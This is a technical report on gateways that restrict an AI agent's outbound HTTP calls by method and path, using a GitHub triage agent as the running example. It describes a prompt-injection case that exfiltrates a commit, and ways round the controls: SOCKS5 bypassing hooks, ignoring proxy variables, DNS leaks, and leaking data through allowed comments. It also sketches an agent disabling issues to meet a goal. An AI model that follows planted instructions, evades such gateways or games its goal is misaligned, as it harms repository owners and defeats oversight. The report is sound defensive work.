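# Gateways that restrict an AI agent's outbound API calls by HTTP method and path

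## What an agent sends when it calls an API, and what a gateway checks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and carries them out through tools, shell commands or calls to outside services. Many of those services offer an application programming interface (API), a set of operations that other programs can call over the network. Most web APIs use the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), which browsers also use to fetch pages. An agent usually files a bug report or shuts down a cloud server by sending an HTTP request.

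A method-and-path gateway sits between the agent and the network and checks each request's host (the name of the receiving server), method (a verb such as GET or DELETE) and path (the part of the URL after the host, which names the resource). An administrator lists the combinations the agent needs for its job. The gateway forwards requests that match the list and refuses the rest.

### One request to GitHub

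GitHub hosts software projects in repositories. A repository holds a project's code and its history, and usually a list of issues: numbered threads in which people report bugs or ask for features. Somebody has to triage these, which means reading the new ones, asking for missing details and pointing out duplicates. GitHub's *About the REST API* gives triage as an example of work that a program can do through the API. Suppose an agent does it for a single repository, acme/widgets. Having read issue 1347, it posts a comment by sending this:

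```
POST /repos/acme/widgets/issues/1347/comments HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Accept: application/vnd.github+json
X-GitHub-Api-Version: 2026-03-10
User-Agent: triage-agent
Authorization: Bearer YOUR-TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json

{"body": "Which version are you running?"}
```

Everything that a rule on host, method and path needs is in the top two lines.

The method here is POST. According to GitHub's *Resources in the REST API*, the API where possible uses GET to retrieve, POST to create, PATCH to update, PUT to replace and DELETE to delete. The HTTP standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), makes a coarser distinction. It defines GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE as "safe" methods, meaning that the client asks only to read and expects to change nothing on the server. This definition covers only what the client asks for, and a badly designed service can still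 change data in response to a GET.

The path follows a pattern in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issue comments*, /repos/{owner}/{repo}/issues/{issue_number}/comments, where the caller fills in the parts in curly brackets. The host, method and path pattern together identify an endpoint, which is one operation of the service. If the agent sends GET to the same path instead of POST, GitHub returns the existing comments. The agent can add a query string to the GET request after the path, which ends at the question mark. For example, ?per_page=100&page=2 asks for the second hundred comments. Without a query string, GitHub returns thirty.

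The other lines above the gap are headers, which describe the request and the answer the caller wants. GitHub rejects requests without a User-Agent header. The Authorization header carries the credential, here a token, which GitHub uses to identify the account and determine what it may do. Anyone who copies the token can act with the same rights, so GitHub advises users to guard it like a password.

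The request body follows the blank line. Here it is a small piece of structured text containing the comment. A rule on method and path does not cover the body, and the top two lines of the request are the same whether the comment is a sensible question, an insult or a pasted password.

Newer versions of HTTP encode these parts differently, but Fielding and colleagues define one set of meanings for all three major versions, so a rule about methods and paths doesn't need to change with the version.

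### What a list of hosts lets through

A simpler control would list only the hosts that the agent may contact. The triage agent needs api.github.com, so the list would have to include it and would then allow every request to that host. The agent reads the issue by sending GET to /repos/acme/widgets/issues/1347. It could delete the repository by sending DELETE to /repos/acme/widgets, as a reply in the forum thread *How can I delete a repository using the GitHub REST API* explains. A list of hosts can't allow the first request and block the second, because both go to api.github.com.

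An agent with a shell can delete a repository with a one-line command, including a flag that skips the confirmation prompt, according to *gh-repo-delete* (2026), a manual page for GitHub's command-line tool. GitHub's *Deleting a repository* warns that deletion permanently removes team permissions, and that deleting a private repository also deletes all its forks, the copies other people have made of it. GitHub can restore some deleted repositories within 90 days.

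GitHub checks permissions before it deletes a repository. The account needs admin rights, and the command-line tool needs a token with the delete_repo permission. An administrator who filters only by host relies entirely on the token having been issued carefully.

That one host name serves many operations. *GitHub Repos API*, in API Evangelist's third-party catalogue, lists 209 operations on 126 paths in the repository part of the API alone, including 108 that use GET and 34 that use DELETE. A gateway needs both the method and the path to identify what a request will do. The path alone is not enough because operations far outnumber paths. At /repos/acme/widgets, for example, GET reads the repository's details, PATCH changes its settings and DELETE removes it. The method alone is not enough either, since POST creates a harmless comment at one path and merges two branches at another.

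On GitHub, a pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it adds the change to the project.

| What the agent tries to do | Method | Path on api.github.com | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an issue | GET | /repos/acme/widgets/issues/1347 | Allow |
| Read its comments | GET | /repos/acme/widgets/issues/1347/comments | Allow |
| Post a comment | POST | /repos/acme/widgets/issues/1347/comments | Allow |
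| Fetch a source file | GET | /repos/acme/widgets/contents/src/main.py | Allow |
| Delete somebody's comment | DELETE | /repos/acme/widgets/issues/comments/52 | Refuse |
| Merge a pull request | PUT | /repos/acme/widgets/pulls/1350/merge | Refuse |
| Change the settings | PATCH | /repos/acme/widgets | Refuse |
| Delete the repository | DELETE | /repos/acme/widgets | Refuse |

The agent must not push code either. The version-control program git normally sends a push in its own format to a different host, github.com, and the administrator gives the agent no access to that host.

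The rule already allows slightly more than the job requires. GitHub treats every pull request as an issue and uses the same endpoint for comments on both. A rule that lets an agent comment on any issue in acme/widgets therefore also lets it comment on the repository's pull requests, even if the administrator didn't think of that.

### Default deny

The administrator writes rules only for the four rows marked "Allow". Under default deny, the gateway refuses any request not covered by this list, which is called an allow-list. To list forbidden requests instead, the administrator would have to find all 34 deletions in the repository API and every dangerous PUT, POST and PATCH, then check again whenever GitHub adds an operation. Omissions from an allow-list are also easier to notice because they stop the agent from doing part of its job, while a missing prohibition may go undetected until the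 agent uses the operation it should have blocked.

NVIDIA's tutorial *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* demonstrates the principle with OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off environments with their own rules on files and network use. The reader starts a sandbox with no network rules and requests a page from api.github.com with the command-line program curl. The request fails, and the log records that no network policy matched. The reader then adds a policy that gives curl read-only access to that host, and the same request succeeds. (In the policy file, "endpoint" means a host and port.) Finally, the reader tries to create an issue by sending a POST request to /repos/octocat/hello-world/issues. The policy now permits the connection to GitHub, but OpenShell reads the request inside it and returns status 403, "Forbidden", because read-only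 access doesn't include POST. The log records the method and full path of the refused request.

NVIDIA's read-only setting allows GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. The triage agent could then read every issue but not reply to any, so it would need another rule allowing POST requests to the comments path.

### Mistakes, planted instructions and workarounds

Even without an attack, an agent may send a request that its owner would never have approved, because the model has made a mistake. Suppose a maintainer writes "we can archive this" under a stale issue, and the model takes "this" to mean the repository. The agent then sends a PATCH request to /repos/acme/widgets with the field "archived" set to true. GitHub documents that field for that endpoint, and this setting makes the whole repository read-only.

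Other unwanted requests start with an outsider. In prompt injection, somebody places text in material that the agent will read, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the user. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, gives an example. A user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue. The issue describes a supposed bug and includes a request to run a one-line script and report the output. The script takes the latest commit, the most recent recorded change to the code, and sends it by POST to a server outside the project. When Codex runs the script, the attacker receives the data. Security engineers call this exfiltration, which means moving data to a party who should not have it. The triage agent is an easy target because most of its job is reading text written by strangers.

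The model may also pursue its owner's actual goal in a way the owner doesn't want. Suppose the owner tells the triage agent to reduce the number of open issues to zero. Answering them is slow, but the agent can turn off the repository's issue list by sending a PATCH request to the settings endpoint that sets "has_issues" to false. The agent would be using a workaround that the owner hadn't thought to rule out, even though it understood the task and no intruder was directing it.

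The owner should probably write "never change the settings" into the agent's instructions, but that works only if the model follows it, and in all of these cases the model chose the wrong action. The gateway compares PATCH and /repos/acme/widgets with the allow-list, finds no match and refuses the request. The comparison doesn't include the reason for the request, so neither persuasive text in an issue nor the model's own plausible reasoning can change the result. This holds as long as the agent cannot edit the list and has no other way onto the network.

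This is still a much weaker claim than saying the agent is safe. The gateway limits which operations the agent can request but doesn't change its reasoning, so a model that has accepted a planted instruction will keep following it through whatever requests the list allows. In OpenAI's example, the stolen commit goes to an outside server, and the triage agent's gateway would refuse that request because the host is not on the list. If the attacker had instead asked the agent to post the commit in a comment under the issue, the gateway would have forwarded the request, because a POST to the comments path of acme/widgets is the one write the agent's job requires.

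### Where the technique comes from

Filtering requests at an intermediary is much older than AI agents. HTTP dates from 1990, when GET was its only method, and its designers soon extended it to route requests through intermediaries. Fielding and colleagues describe organizations that send all their requests through a common proxy for security, and corporate firewalls that intercept web traffic to enforce rules on network use. They would call the gateways in this report a kind of proxy, because they reserve "gateway" for an intermediary that stands in front of a server. API gateways, which companies put in front of their own services, and service meshes, which manage traffic between services inside a company, applied rules on method and path before gateways for agents did. Those systems mostly protect a service from its callers, whereas a gateway for an agent restricts the caller, often on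 behalf of a service that somebody else runs.

One of the HTTP standard's reasons for separating safe methods from the others is relevant to agents. Fielding and colleagues write that the distinction lets a client constrain its automated use of unsafe methods "when processing potentially untrusted content".

OpenAI offered a control of this sort on 3 June 2025, the day it gave the cloud version of Codex access to the internet. *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) reports that access was off by default. Users who turned it on could choose which domains the agent could contact and could restrict it to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. Willison thought the method restriction was wise because any of the 71 domains on the preset list of common domains might offer a way to get data out. The setting has no rules for paths, so it is a poor fit for the triage agent. The agent cannot post a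 comment unless the method restriction is turned off, which also lets it send POST, PATCH and DELETE requests to any path on a permitted domain.

Rules on paths close that gap, and by 2026 administrators could write them for agents in at least two products. OpenShell accepts rules for particular paths alongside its read-only setting. Docker's *Organization network access policies* describes rules for the sandboxes in which Docker runs agents. Administrators can match a request's method, path and query parameters, so they can allow only part of an API. Where an organization enforces such a policy, developers cannot widen it with their own rules, and a rule that denies a request overrides any rule that allows it.

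## How traffic is routed to the gateway and decrypted

The gateway can check the triage agent's request to comment on issue 1347 only if the request reaches it in readable form. On an ordinary computer, the agent's program connects directly to api.github.com and encrypts what it sends with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that turns HTTP into HTTPS. The administrator therefore has to route the traffic through the gateway and then enable the gateway to decrypt it.

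### Proxy settings

The easiest way to change the route is to tell programs where the gateway is. Many HTTP tools read the environment variables HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY and send their requests to the address given there. Programs inherit these variables from the process that starts them. In OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy*, the manual for the proxy that runs alongside Codex, both variables are set to port 3128 on 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to reach itself. The gateway can also run elsewhere on the network, as in *HTTP Egress Proxy*, a product page from the access-control company Permit. Permit's customers set the same two variables to the gateway's address, and the agent's software sends a short-lived token with its requests.

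Programs can ignore these variables. Some tools don't support them, and a short Python script can open its own connection to any address. An agent with a shell could also delete the variables, perhaps while trying to fix a network error, and the programs it started afterwards would connect directly.

fnox, a tool that supplies passwords and API keys to other programs, has a proxy that works this way. Its rules cover domain, method and path, much like the ones the triage agent needs. Even so, fnox's *Credential proxy* includes a blunt warning about the proxy: "It is not a sandbox". A process running under the user's account can ignore the variables, read fnox's configuration or run the command that prints a secret. For untrusted agents, fnox's developers recommend a container or virtual machine that blocks direct network access and leaves the proxy as the only way out.

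### Leaving no second route

A program can ignore the proxy variables, but the operating system can enforce the route by blocking any connection that does not go through the proxy.

A firewall can force an agent's traffic through the gateway. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published a design in which the proxy server NGINX carries all outbound traffic from an agent called OpenClaw. Rules in iptables, a Linux firewall tool, drop any outbound traffic that bypasses NGINX. The firewall must still allow the gateway's own outbound traffic, and an agent that could run commands as the gateway's user would share that access. The administrator should therefore run the gateway and the agent under separate accounts or in separate containers.

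A network namespace is a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own network interfaces and routes. An administrator can use one to ensure that an agent can connect only to the gateway. Willison (2025), in *5 posts tagged "codex-cli"*, describes httpjail, an experimental tool that combines an HTTP interceptor with network isolation for an individual process. By default it blocks everything except HTTP, HTTPS and DNS, the system that translates host names into addresses. Because DNS is allowed, a program can still send out some data by hiding it in the names it looks up.

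On some platforms, OpenShell gives the agent no network of its own. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, an agent's container under Docker or Podman has no networking, only a private channel to an outside supervisor process that decides whether to open each connection on the agent's behalf. OpenShell's virtual machines have no network device either. On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, the restriction depends on the cluster's network plug-in, and NVIDIA tells operators to check that the plug-in enforces it.

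Some programs, such as many database clients, have no proxy setting. For these, the system can use transparent capture, which diverts the connection after the program connects as usual. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains how OpenShell does this under Docker and Podman. When the program looks up a permitted host name, OpenShell replies with a made-up address that belongs to the supervisor. When the program connects to that address, OpenShell recovers the host name, checks it against the policy and connects to one of the real addresses it recorded at the lookup. A program that skips the lookup and tries a real address cannot connect.

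In Codex, the operating system's sandbox enforces the network restrictions, and separate settings control commands' network access and the proxy. Both are off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If a user turns on network access but forgets the proxy, every command gets unrestricted direct access. The sandbox's strength also varies by platform. OpenAI's *Permissions* states that the fallback sandbox on Windows, called "unelevated", has weaker network isolation than the "elevated" one.

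### What a relayed tunnel shows

Suppose the agent posts its comment with curl and HTTPS_PROXY is set. The first thing curl sends to the proxy is a short request in plain text:

```
CONNECT api.github.com:443 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com:443
```

A client uses the HTTP method CONNECT to ask a proxy to open a connection to a host and port. The proxy opens it, replies with status 200 and then copies bytes in both directions. curl sets up TLS directly with GitHub through this tunnel, and only then sends the request line, which contains POST and the path of the comments endpoint.

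A proxy that relays an encrypted tunnel without decrypting it has access only to the host name, the port, and the timing and volume of the traffic. It can refuse tunnels to hosts that aren't on its allowlist. But if it allows a tunnel to api.github.com, it can't distinguish a request to post a comment from one to delete a repository, so it can restrict only which hosts the agent reaches.

Under transparent capture, the client sends no CONNECT request, so the gateway has to get the host name from the earlier DNS lookup or from SNI, the host name that a client normally sends unencrypted at the start of a TLS connection. Neither the DNS lookup nor SNI contains the HTTP method or path.

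### TLS termination

To read the request, the gateway has to impersonate GitHub to the agent, which TLS is designed to prevent. When curl connects to api.github.com, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that name. Curl checks the signature against its trust store, a list of the certificate authorities (CAs) whose signatures it accepts. A certificate that the gateway made for itself would fail this check.

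The administrator gets around the check by creating a private CA for the gateway and adding it to the trust stores inside the sandbox. The comment on issue 1347 then travels like this:

1. Curl sends CONNECT api.github.com:443, and the gateway checks the host.
2. The gateway replies with status 200 but doesn't connect curl to GitHub. It creates a certificate for api.github.com and signs it with the private CA.
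3. Curl finds the CA in its trust store, accepts the certificate and sets up TLS with the gateway.
4. Curl sends the POST request. The gateway decrypts it and compares the host, method and path with the allow-list.
5. If a rule matches, the gateway sends the request to GitHub over a second TLS connection. If none matches, it returns status 403 and GitHub never receives the request.
6. The gateway decrypts GitHub's response, encrypts it again for curl and passes it on.

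This process is called TLS termination. Vaughan (2026) describes nearly the same sequence for Codex in *Codex CLI MITM Hooks*. "MITM" stands for "man in the middle", the usual name for an attack that works the same way, except that here the sandbox's owner has agreed to the interception.

Curl can no longer check GitHub's certificate, because it only receives the gateway's. The gateway has to make that check instead, as fnox does. If it didn't, anybody on the network between the gateway and GitHub could pose as GitHub.

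Whether path rules hold also depends on how the gateway handles open connections. HTTP programs often send many requests over one connection, so the gateway has to check every request, not just the first. The reinforcement learning sandboxes in *Avalon-M1* (2026) use a proxy that checks the host, path and method of every request inside the TLS tunnel. When a sandbox moves from its setup policy to the stricter agent policy, the proxy closes every connection that was open under the old one. OpenShell also closes old connections when an administrator changes its rules.

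The host name appears twice, once in the CONNECT request and again inside the encrypted request. An agent might open a tunnel to a permitted host and then name a different host inside it. If one server handles many sites, the request could reach a site that isn't permitted. OpenShell requires the two names to match.

Programs keep their trust stores in different places, so adding the CA takes several settings. OpenShell sets six environment variables to cover Node.js, Deno, Python's requests library, curl, git and programs that use a common default. Vaughan notes that Java and Electron applications often need their own configuration. Until they have it, they reject the gateway's certificate and their requests fail, which stops the agent's work but doesn't let any traffic through.

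### What Permit, Codex and OpenShell decrypt

Permit's proxy has two modes for HTTPS. In passthrough mode, the default, it relays the tunnel and matches requests by domain only. In intercept mode, it decrypts requests and also matches their path and method. A rule that allows only POST requests to the comments path cannot match an HTTPS request in passthrough mode, because only rules that have no path and cover all methods can match there. Under default deny, Permit would therefore block the triage agent's comments. If an administrator allowed all of api.github.com to fix this, Permit would restrict the agent only by host.

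OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a "limited" mode and a "full" mode for Codex's proxy. Limited mode allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. The proxy has to decrypt HTTPS traffic to check the method, so in limited mode it blocks HTTPS tunnels if the user hasn't turned decryption on.

Limited mode also disables SOCKS5, a proxy protocol that relays connections of any kind without interpreting HTTP. When OpenAI added SOCKS5 support in January, it blocked the protocol in limited mode "to prevent method-policy bypass" (OpenAI, 2026).

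The triage agent has to send POST requests, so it needs full mode. In that mode, users can attach "hooks", which are rules on method and path prefix that apply after decryption, to api.github.com. Codex refuses any HTTPS request to that host that doesn't match a hook. But SOCKS5 is on by default in full mode, and Vaughan reports that hooks don't apply to it. If that is still true, a program could avoid the hooks by sending its request to the SOCKS5 port, so users who rely on hooks should turn SOCKS5 off.

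OpenShell checks the first bytes of each connection and, if they are the opening message of TLS, terminates TLS with a CA that it created for that sandbox. It does this even for endpoints (hosts and ports) that have no rules on requests, where it allows any method and path. To have OpenShell check methods and paths, the administrator marks the endpoint "protocol: rest" and adds rules. The administrator must also set enforcement to "enforce", because the default setting logs violations but still forwards the requests.

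### Which program made the request

A sandbox usually holds many programs. The triage agent's sandbox might contain gh (GitHub's command-line tool), curl, Python and a package installer. A rule on host, method and path applies equally to all of them.

OpenShell can limit a rule to particular programs. This policy gives gh read-only access to GitHub's API:

```
network_policies:
  triage:
    name: triage
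    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/gh
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        access: read-only
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
```

OpenShell allows a connection only if the destination and the calling program both match entries in the same block. Under this policy, gh can read issue 1347, but OpenShell refuses the same GET request from a Python script.

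OpenShell checks which program is making a connection, so another program can't gain access by claiming to be gh. In one edition of NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, the proxy uses the Linux kernel's record of which file the process is running and which programs started it. In another edition, the trusted component that isolates the sandbox identifies the program. In both, OpenShell computes a SHA-256 digest, a fingerprint of the program file's contents, the first time it encounters the program. If the file is later replaced, the digest changes and OpenShell refuses the connection. OpenShell trusts the first digest, so it can't detect that an attacker replaced the file before its first use.

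Binding rules to programs is most useful when several tools need different services. The administrator can let the package installer reach only a package registry and gh reach only GitHub. If a malicious package runs code during installation, that code can't contact GitHub directly, even though gh can from the same sandbox.

Checking which program made a call is weaker against the agent itself, which can run gh with any arguments. Malicious code could do the same if it were written to use gh. A rule for Python covers every Python script, because the digest identifies the interpreter, not the script. OpenShell also accepts a match on a program's ancestors, so an administrator who lists the agent's main program gives the same access to every program the agent starts.

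Red Hat (2026) tested OpenShell with a command that a prompt injection might produce. It used curl to send the process's environment variables, where programs often keep keys, to an attacker's server. OpenShell refused the connection, so the secrets stayed in the sandbox. But the server wasn't on the allow-list, so a plain list of hosts would have stopped the command too. The test therefore provides little evidence about the value of checking the program or the path.

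Permit identifies the agent instead of the program. Each agent's token belongs to one "workflow", Permit's name for a set of permitted domains and rules, so two agents can use the same gateway under different rules. The gateway probably can't use the token to distinguish gh from a Python script started by the same agent, because both can use the agent's proxy settings.

### Traffic that the gateway cannot read

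Certificate pinning is designed to prevent TLS interception. A program that uses pinning accepts only a certificate or key that its developer chose in advance, so adding a CA to the trust store has no effect. devsandbox, a sandbox for development tools, has a setting that turns interception off, partly for programs that use pinning. The proxy then records only the host name from each CONNECT request.

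Some services require the caller to prove its identity with a client certificate, by signing part of the TLS setup with a private key. The gateway splits the connection in two, and a signature for one half isn't valid for the other, so the gateway can't complete the connection to the service unless it has the private key. For these endpoints, NVIDIA's OpenShell has a "tls: skip" setting, which makes it relay the encrypted traffic without reading it.

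HTTP/3, the newest version of HTTP, runs over QUIC, a protocol that uses UDP. An ordinary CONNECT tunnel carries a TCP connection, so a gateway built around such tunnels won't receive HTTP/3 requests. If the administrator blocks UDP between the sandbox and the internet, programs that support HTTP/3 normally fall back to an older version, and their requests then reach the gateway.

Some traffic isn't HTTP, so it has no method or path to check. For example, a PostgreSQL client sends database queries in its own format. OpenShell can restrict which program connects to which database server, but it doesn't inspect what the program sends. WebSocket connections begin as HTTP requests and then switch to a stream of messages, which need separate rules.

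A gateway may also support less of HTTP than the service does. fnox intercepts only HTTP/1.1 requests on port 443, limits requests and responses to 10 MiB, and requires the length of each request body in advance. Posting a short comment on GitHub would still work, but an upload larger than 10 MiB would fail.

When the gateway can't read traffic to a host, the administrator can block the host or allow it without inspection. Allowing it may be reasonable for a service where the agent can do little damage, but doing so for api.github.com would remove every restriction the path rules provide.

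Some requests bypass the gateway because another machine or process sends them. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for calling tools on a server. Suppose the triage agent uses an MCP server that runs outside the sandbox and has its own GitHub token. When the agent tells the server to merge pull request 1350, the server sends the PUT request from its own network. The gateway handles at most the agent's message to the server. OpenAI's *Permissions* documents this limit for Codex, where permission profiles cover commands that run in the local sandbox, while MCP servers, app connectors and browser tools have separate controls. The administrator has to put such a server behind a gateway too, or restrict the server's token.

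### Plaintext in one place

A gateway that terminates TLS has unencrypted access to everything the agent sends and receives over the connections it decrypts. For the triage agent, this includes the GitHub token, source code from the repository and the text of every issue, as well as the prompts if calls to its language model take the same route. An attacker who breaks into the gateway can copy all of this or change it in transit. CNCF's author adds, more generally, that a proxy is another component to secure and monitor.

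The private CA's key also needs protection, because an attacker on the network who has it could pose as any website to any program that trusts the CA. Codex stores the key in a file in its own directory. fnox keeps it only in memory and deletes the public certificate file when the session ends. OpenShell creates a new CA for each sandbox, which limits the damage from a stolen key to that sandbox. Administrators should add a private CA only to the sandbox's trust stores, not the whole machine's, where the user's own browser might accept it.

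Logs can expose data long after the request. fnox records the method, domain, path and the name of the secret it used, but no headers or bodies. Codex's audit events leave out even the full path. This keeps sensitive data in URLs out of the log, but makes it harder to find out later which repository an agent tried to delete.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes AEGIS, a relay between applications and language-model providers that is designed to hide the plaintext from the gateway's operator. The relay runs inside an enclave, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Clients can verify which software is running there before they send anything. This reduces their need to trust the operator, although a flaw in the relay's code could still expose the data.

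*Connection Escrow* (2026) inspects requests without terminating TLS. It attaches probes to the functions that programs use to encrypt data, reads each request just before encryption and holds it until a separate verifier decides whether to release it. The TLS connection still runs from the program to the service, so no private CA is needed. In a demonstration with programs in Python, C and Go, the system released a GET request and then stopped a POST request on the same connection before it reached the server. The verifier scored features such as sensitive keywords and card-like numbers, but a verifier at this point could also apply a rule on method and path.

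Finding the right function to probe is difficult. Python used a shared encryption library, the C program had a copy of the library built in, and Go has its own implementation, so each needed a different probe. A probe on the shared library would miss Go programs, including gh, which the triage agent uses.

### How much time interception adds

Each new connection through a TLS-terminating gateway needs two TLS handshakes instead of one, and the gateway must decrypt, check and re-encrypt every request. Vaughan warns that this adds latency in Codex and advises users with heavy traffic to measure it, but gives no figure. I found no published measurement for an agent's ordinary API calls through such a gateway, though related systems give some idea of the added latency.

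*The Proxy Knows Too Much* measured its relay against a test server on the local network side, so the results exclude internet delays. For small requests, the relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds when run in an enclave and 3.7 milliseconds when run as an ordinary process. The delay stayed nearly constant for request bodies up to about 10 KB, which is much larger than a typical issue comment.

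Heavy traffic doesn't necessarily increase the delay a gateway adds to each request. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) tested a gateway for language-model calls with 1,000 and then 2,000 simulated users, or about 1,100 and 2,300 requests per second. The added delay was essentially the same at both levels. It was measured only until the upstream server began to respond, so it excludes any time spent processing the response body.

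Checking the path causes only part of the delay a proxy adds. *Enforcing Application-Layer Policies in eBPF* (2026) broke down the delay from a proxy between the services of a test application, using a minimal policy that routed requests by HTTP path. Policy enforcement accounted for 7% of the time per request. Parsing HTTP and moving data between the application and the proxy also added time.

For an agent, these delays are small next to the time its language model takes. *Airlock* (2026) tested a sandbox that holds each new HTTPS connection until it has recorded the connection in a ledger. The ledger raised the average time per task from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, or 4%, and model calls accounted for more than 70% of the total. The 4% increase reflects the ledger, not TLS termination. If a gateway added 6 milliseconds to each of 200 GitHub requests, the triage agent would finish about 1.2 seconds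 later.

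## How a rule matches a method and a path

After decrypting the triage agent's request, the gateway has a host, a method, a path and perhaps a query string. It then decides like this:

```
decide(request):
    host, method, path, query = parse(request)
    path = normalize(path)         # one spelling per path
    if path cannot be normalized:
        refuse

    rules = all rules that apply to host
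    if any deny rule in rules matches method, path and query:
        refuse
    if any allow rule in rules matches method, path and query:
        forward the request
    refuse
```

A rule matches only if all of its parts match the same request. If one rule allows GET on source files and another allows POST on comments, the agent still can't send a POST to a source file's path. The order of the rules doesn't matter, because a single matching deny rule is enough to refuse the request. The gateway also refuses any request that no rule matches, which is called default deny.

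Products differ in the order in which they check rules. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* describes OpenShell as checking deny rules after allow rules, while Docker's flowchart puts deny rules first. The result is the same because a matching deny rule overrides any matching allow rule in both products.

### How OpenShell and Docker combine rules

In an OpenShell policy, each endpoint (a host and port) has either a preset such as "read-only" or its own list of allow rules, but not both. The administrator can add deny rules to block some of the requests the endpoint would otherwise allow. One of NVIDIA's examples gives an agent the "read-write" preset on api.github.com and adds deny rules for reviewing pull requests, changing branch protection and accessing rulesets, which are GitHub's rules about who may change which branches. An agent under this policy can't approve a pull request, but it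 can still merge one, because the preset allows PUT and no deny rule covers the merge path.

Docker has two kinds of rule. A network rule covers a whole host, and an HTTP rule covers particular methods and paths on it. Docker's *Policy concepts* explains how they interact, and the table applies this to two requests the triage agent might make.

| Rules covering api.github.com | Comment on issue 1347 | Delete the repository |
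|---|---|---|
| HTTP rule allows POST to the comments path | Allow | Refuse |
| The same HTTP rule, and a network rule allows the host | Allow | Allow |
| Network rule allows the host, HTTP rule denies DELETE on every path | Allow | Refuse |
| HTTP rule allows POST to the comments path, network rule denies the host | Refuse | Refuse |

Allow rules only add access, so a narrow HTTP rule doesn't restrict the agent if a broader rule already allows the whole host. An administrator could easily create the combination in the second row by allowing the host, perhaps while setting up the sandbox, and later adding a narrow rule that they expect to limit the agent.

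A preset can cause the same problem. Docker's *Local policy* describes a preset called "Balanced", whose baseline allow-list includes code hosts. If that list contains a network rule for api.github.com, the administrator's HTTP allow rules restrict nothing. `sbx policy ls` lists the rules in force. The "Locked Down" preset has no baseline rules, so it is a better starting point for the triage agent.

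Under either preset, Docker blocks a request that no rule matches and asks the developer whether to approve it. Docker describes this as approving a destination, which probably means the whole host. If so, a developer who approves api.github.com to let the agent post one comment also lets it delete the repository.

When several policies apply to one sandbox, Docker merges them, and a deny rule in any policy overrides an allow rule in another. Docker's *Organization policies* gives the example of a company that denies paste.example.com to everyone, so its data team can't reach the site even though the team's own policy allows it. NVIDIA explains that OpenShell instead applies a global policy in full to every sandbox, without merging it with the sandbox's own policy, and rejects changes to individual sandboxes' policies until the administrator removes the global policy.

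Sail's rules can also match methods and paths, but Sail applies only the most specific entry for a host. A restriction under `*` therefore covers only hosts without their own entry. If someone adds an entry for api.github.com, that entry must repeat the restriction to keep it in force for that host.

### Safe and idempotent methods

The HTTP standard, RFC 9110, classifies methods by two properties that are easy to confuse. One is safety, which GET and some other methods have because their "defined semantics are essentially read-only". Under the standard, reasonable use of a safe method shouldn't cause harm, loss of property or an unusual load on the server.

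A method is idempotent if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect on the server as sending it once. All safe methods are idempotent, and so are PUT and DELETE, according to MDN's *Idempotent*, an entry in Mozilla's reference for web developers. POST and PATCH are not guaranteed to be idempotent.

Idempotence matters when a request fails partway. If the triage agent posts a comment and the connection drops before GitHub responds, the agent can't tell whether the comment arrived. Sending the POST again may leave two identical comments under the issue. For the same reason, a gateway shouldn't automatically resend a POST after a network error.

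Idempotence has no bearing on whether the gateway should allow a request. Deleting a repository is idempotent because repeating the DELETE request has no further effect. An administrator who allowed only idempotent methods, thinking they were harmless, would allow that deletion but block a POST request that adds a comment.

Safety is more useful for writing rules, but the service has to ensure that its safe methods are read-only. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* says the application on the server is responsible for this, because web server software such as Apache or Nginx can't enforce it.

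The set of safe methods can also grow. The IETF draft *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) defines a method for searches too long or complex to fit in a URL. QUERY is safe and idempotent, but the client puts the search in the request body, as it would with POST. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists it as RFC 10008. A read-only preset that names only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS refuses QUERY requests until somebody updates it, which may block a legitimate search but doesn't let a write through.

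### What the presets allow on GitHub

OpenShell's "read-only" preset and Docker's "Read-only" button both select GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. OpenShell's "read-write" preset adds POST, PUT and PATCH, and "full" allows every method. On GitHub, the two narrower presets give these results:

| What the agent tries to do | Method | read-only | read-write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read issue 1347 | GET | Allow | Allow |
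| Comment on it | POST | Refuse | Allow |
| Merge pull request 1350 | PUT | Refuse | Allow |
| Archive the repository | PATCH | Refuse | Allow |
| Delete a comment | DELETE | Refuse | Refuse |

The "read-write" preset blocks an agent from deleting a comment but lets it merge code. The preset is presumably meant to allow changes while preventing destruction, but methods other than DELETE can also destroy content. GitHub lets callers edit comments with PATCH, so an agent that can't delete a comment could still replace its whole text with a full stop.

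A PUT request can also write code to a repository without git. In NVIDIA's GitHub tutorial, the coding agent Claude Code tries to create a file by sending PUT to /repos/{org}/{repo}/contents/hello_world.py. The tutorial's policy allows only reads from the API, so OpenShell refuses the request. The "read-write" preset would have allowed it.

A preset also applies to every path on the host. With "read-write", the triage agent could comment on issues in any repository its token permits, including an attacker's public repository. Neither preset fits an agent that needs only one kind of write in one repository, so the administrator has to write rules for paths.

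### Wildcards in paths

Issue numbers change with every request, so a rule needs a pattern that matches many paths. Most gateways use globs, in which an asterisk matches text that can vary, but how much text it matches depends on the gateway.

In Docker's patterns, `*` matches only within one segment (the part of a path between two slashes), and `**` matches any number of segments. Coder's *Rules engine documentation* describes a firewall that restricts agents in the company's development environments. In that firewall's patterns, `*` matches exactly one segment at the beginning or in the middle, but one or more at the end. In OpenShell's current schema, `*` and `**` both match any number of characters, including slashes.

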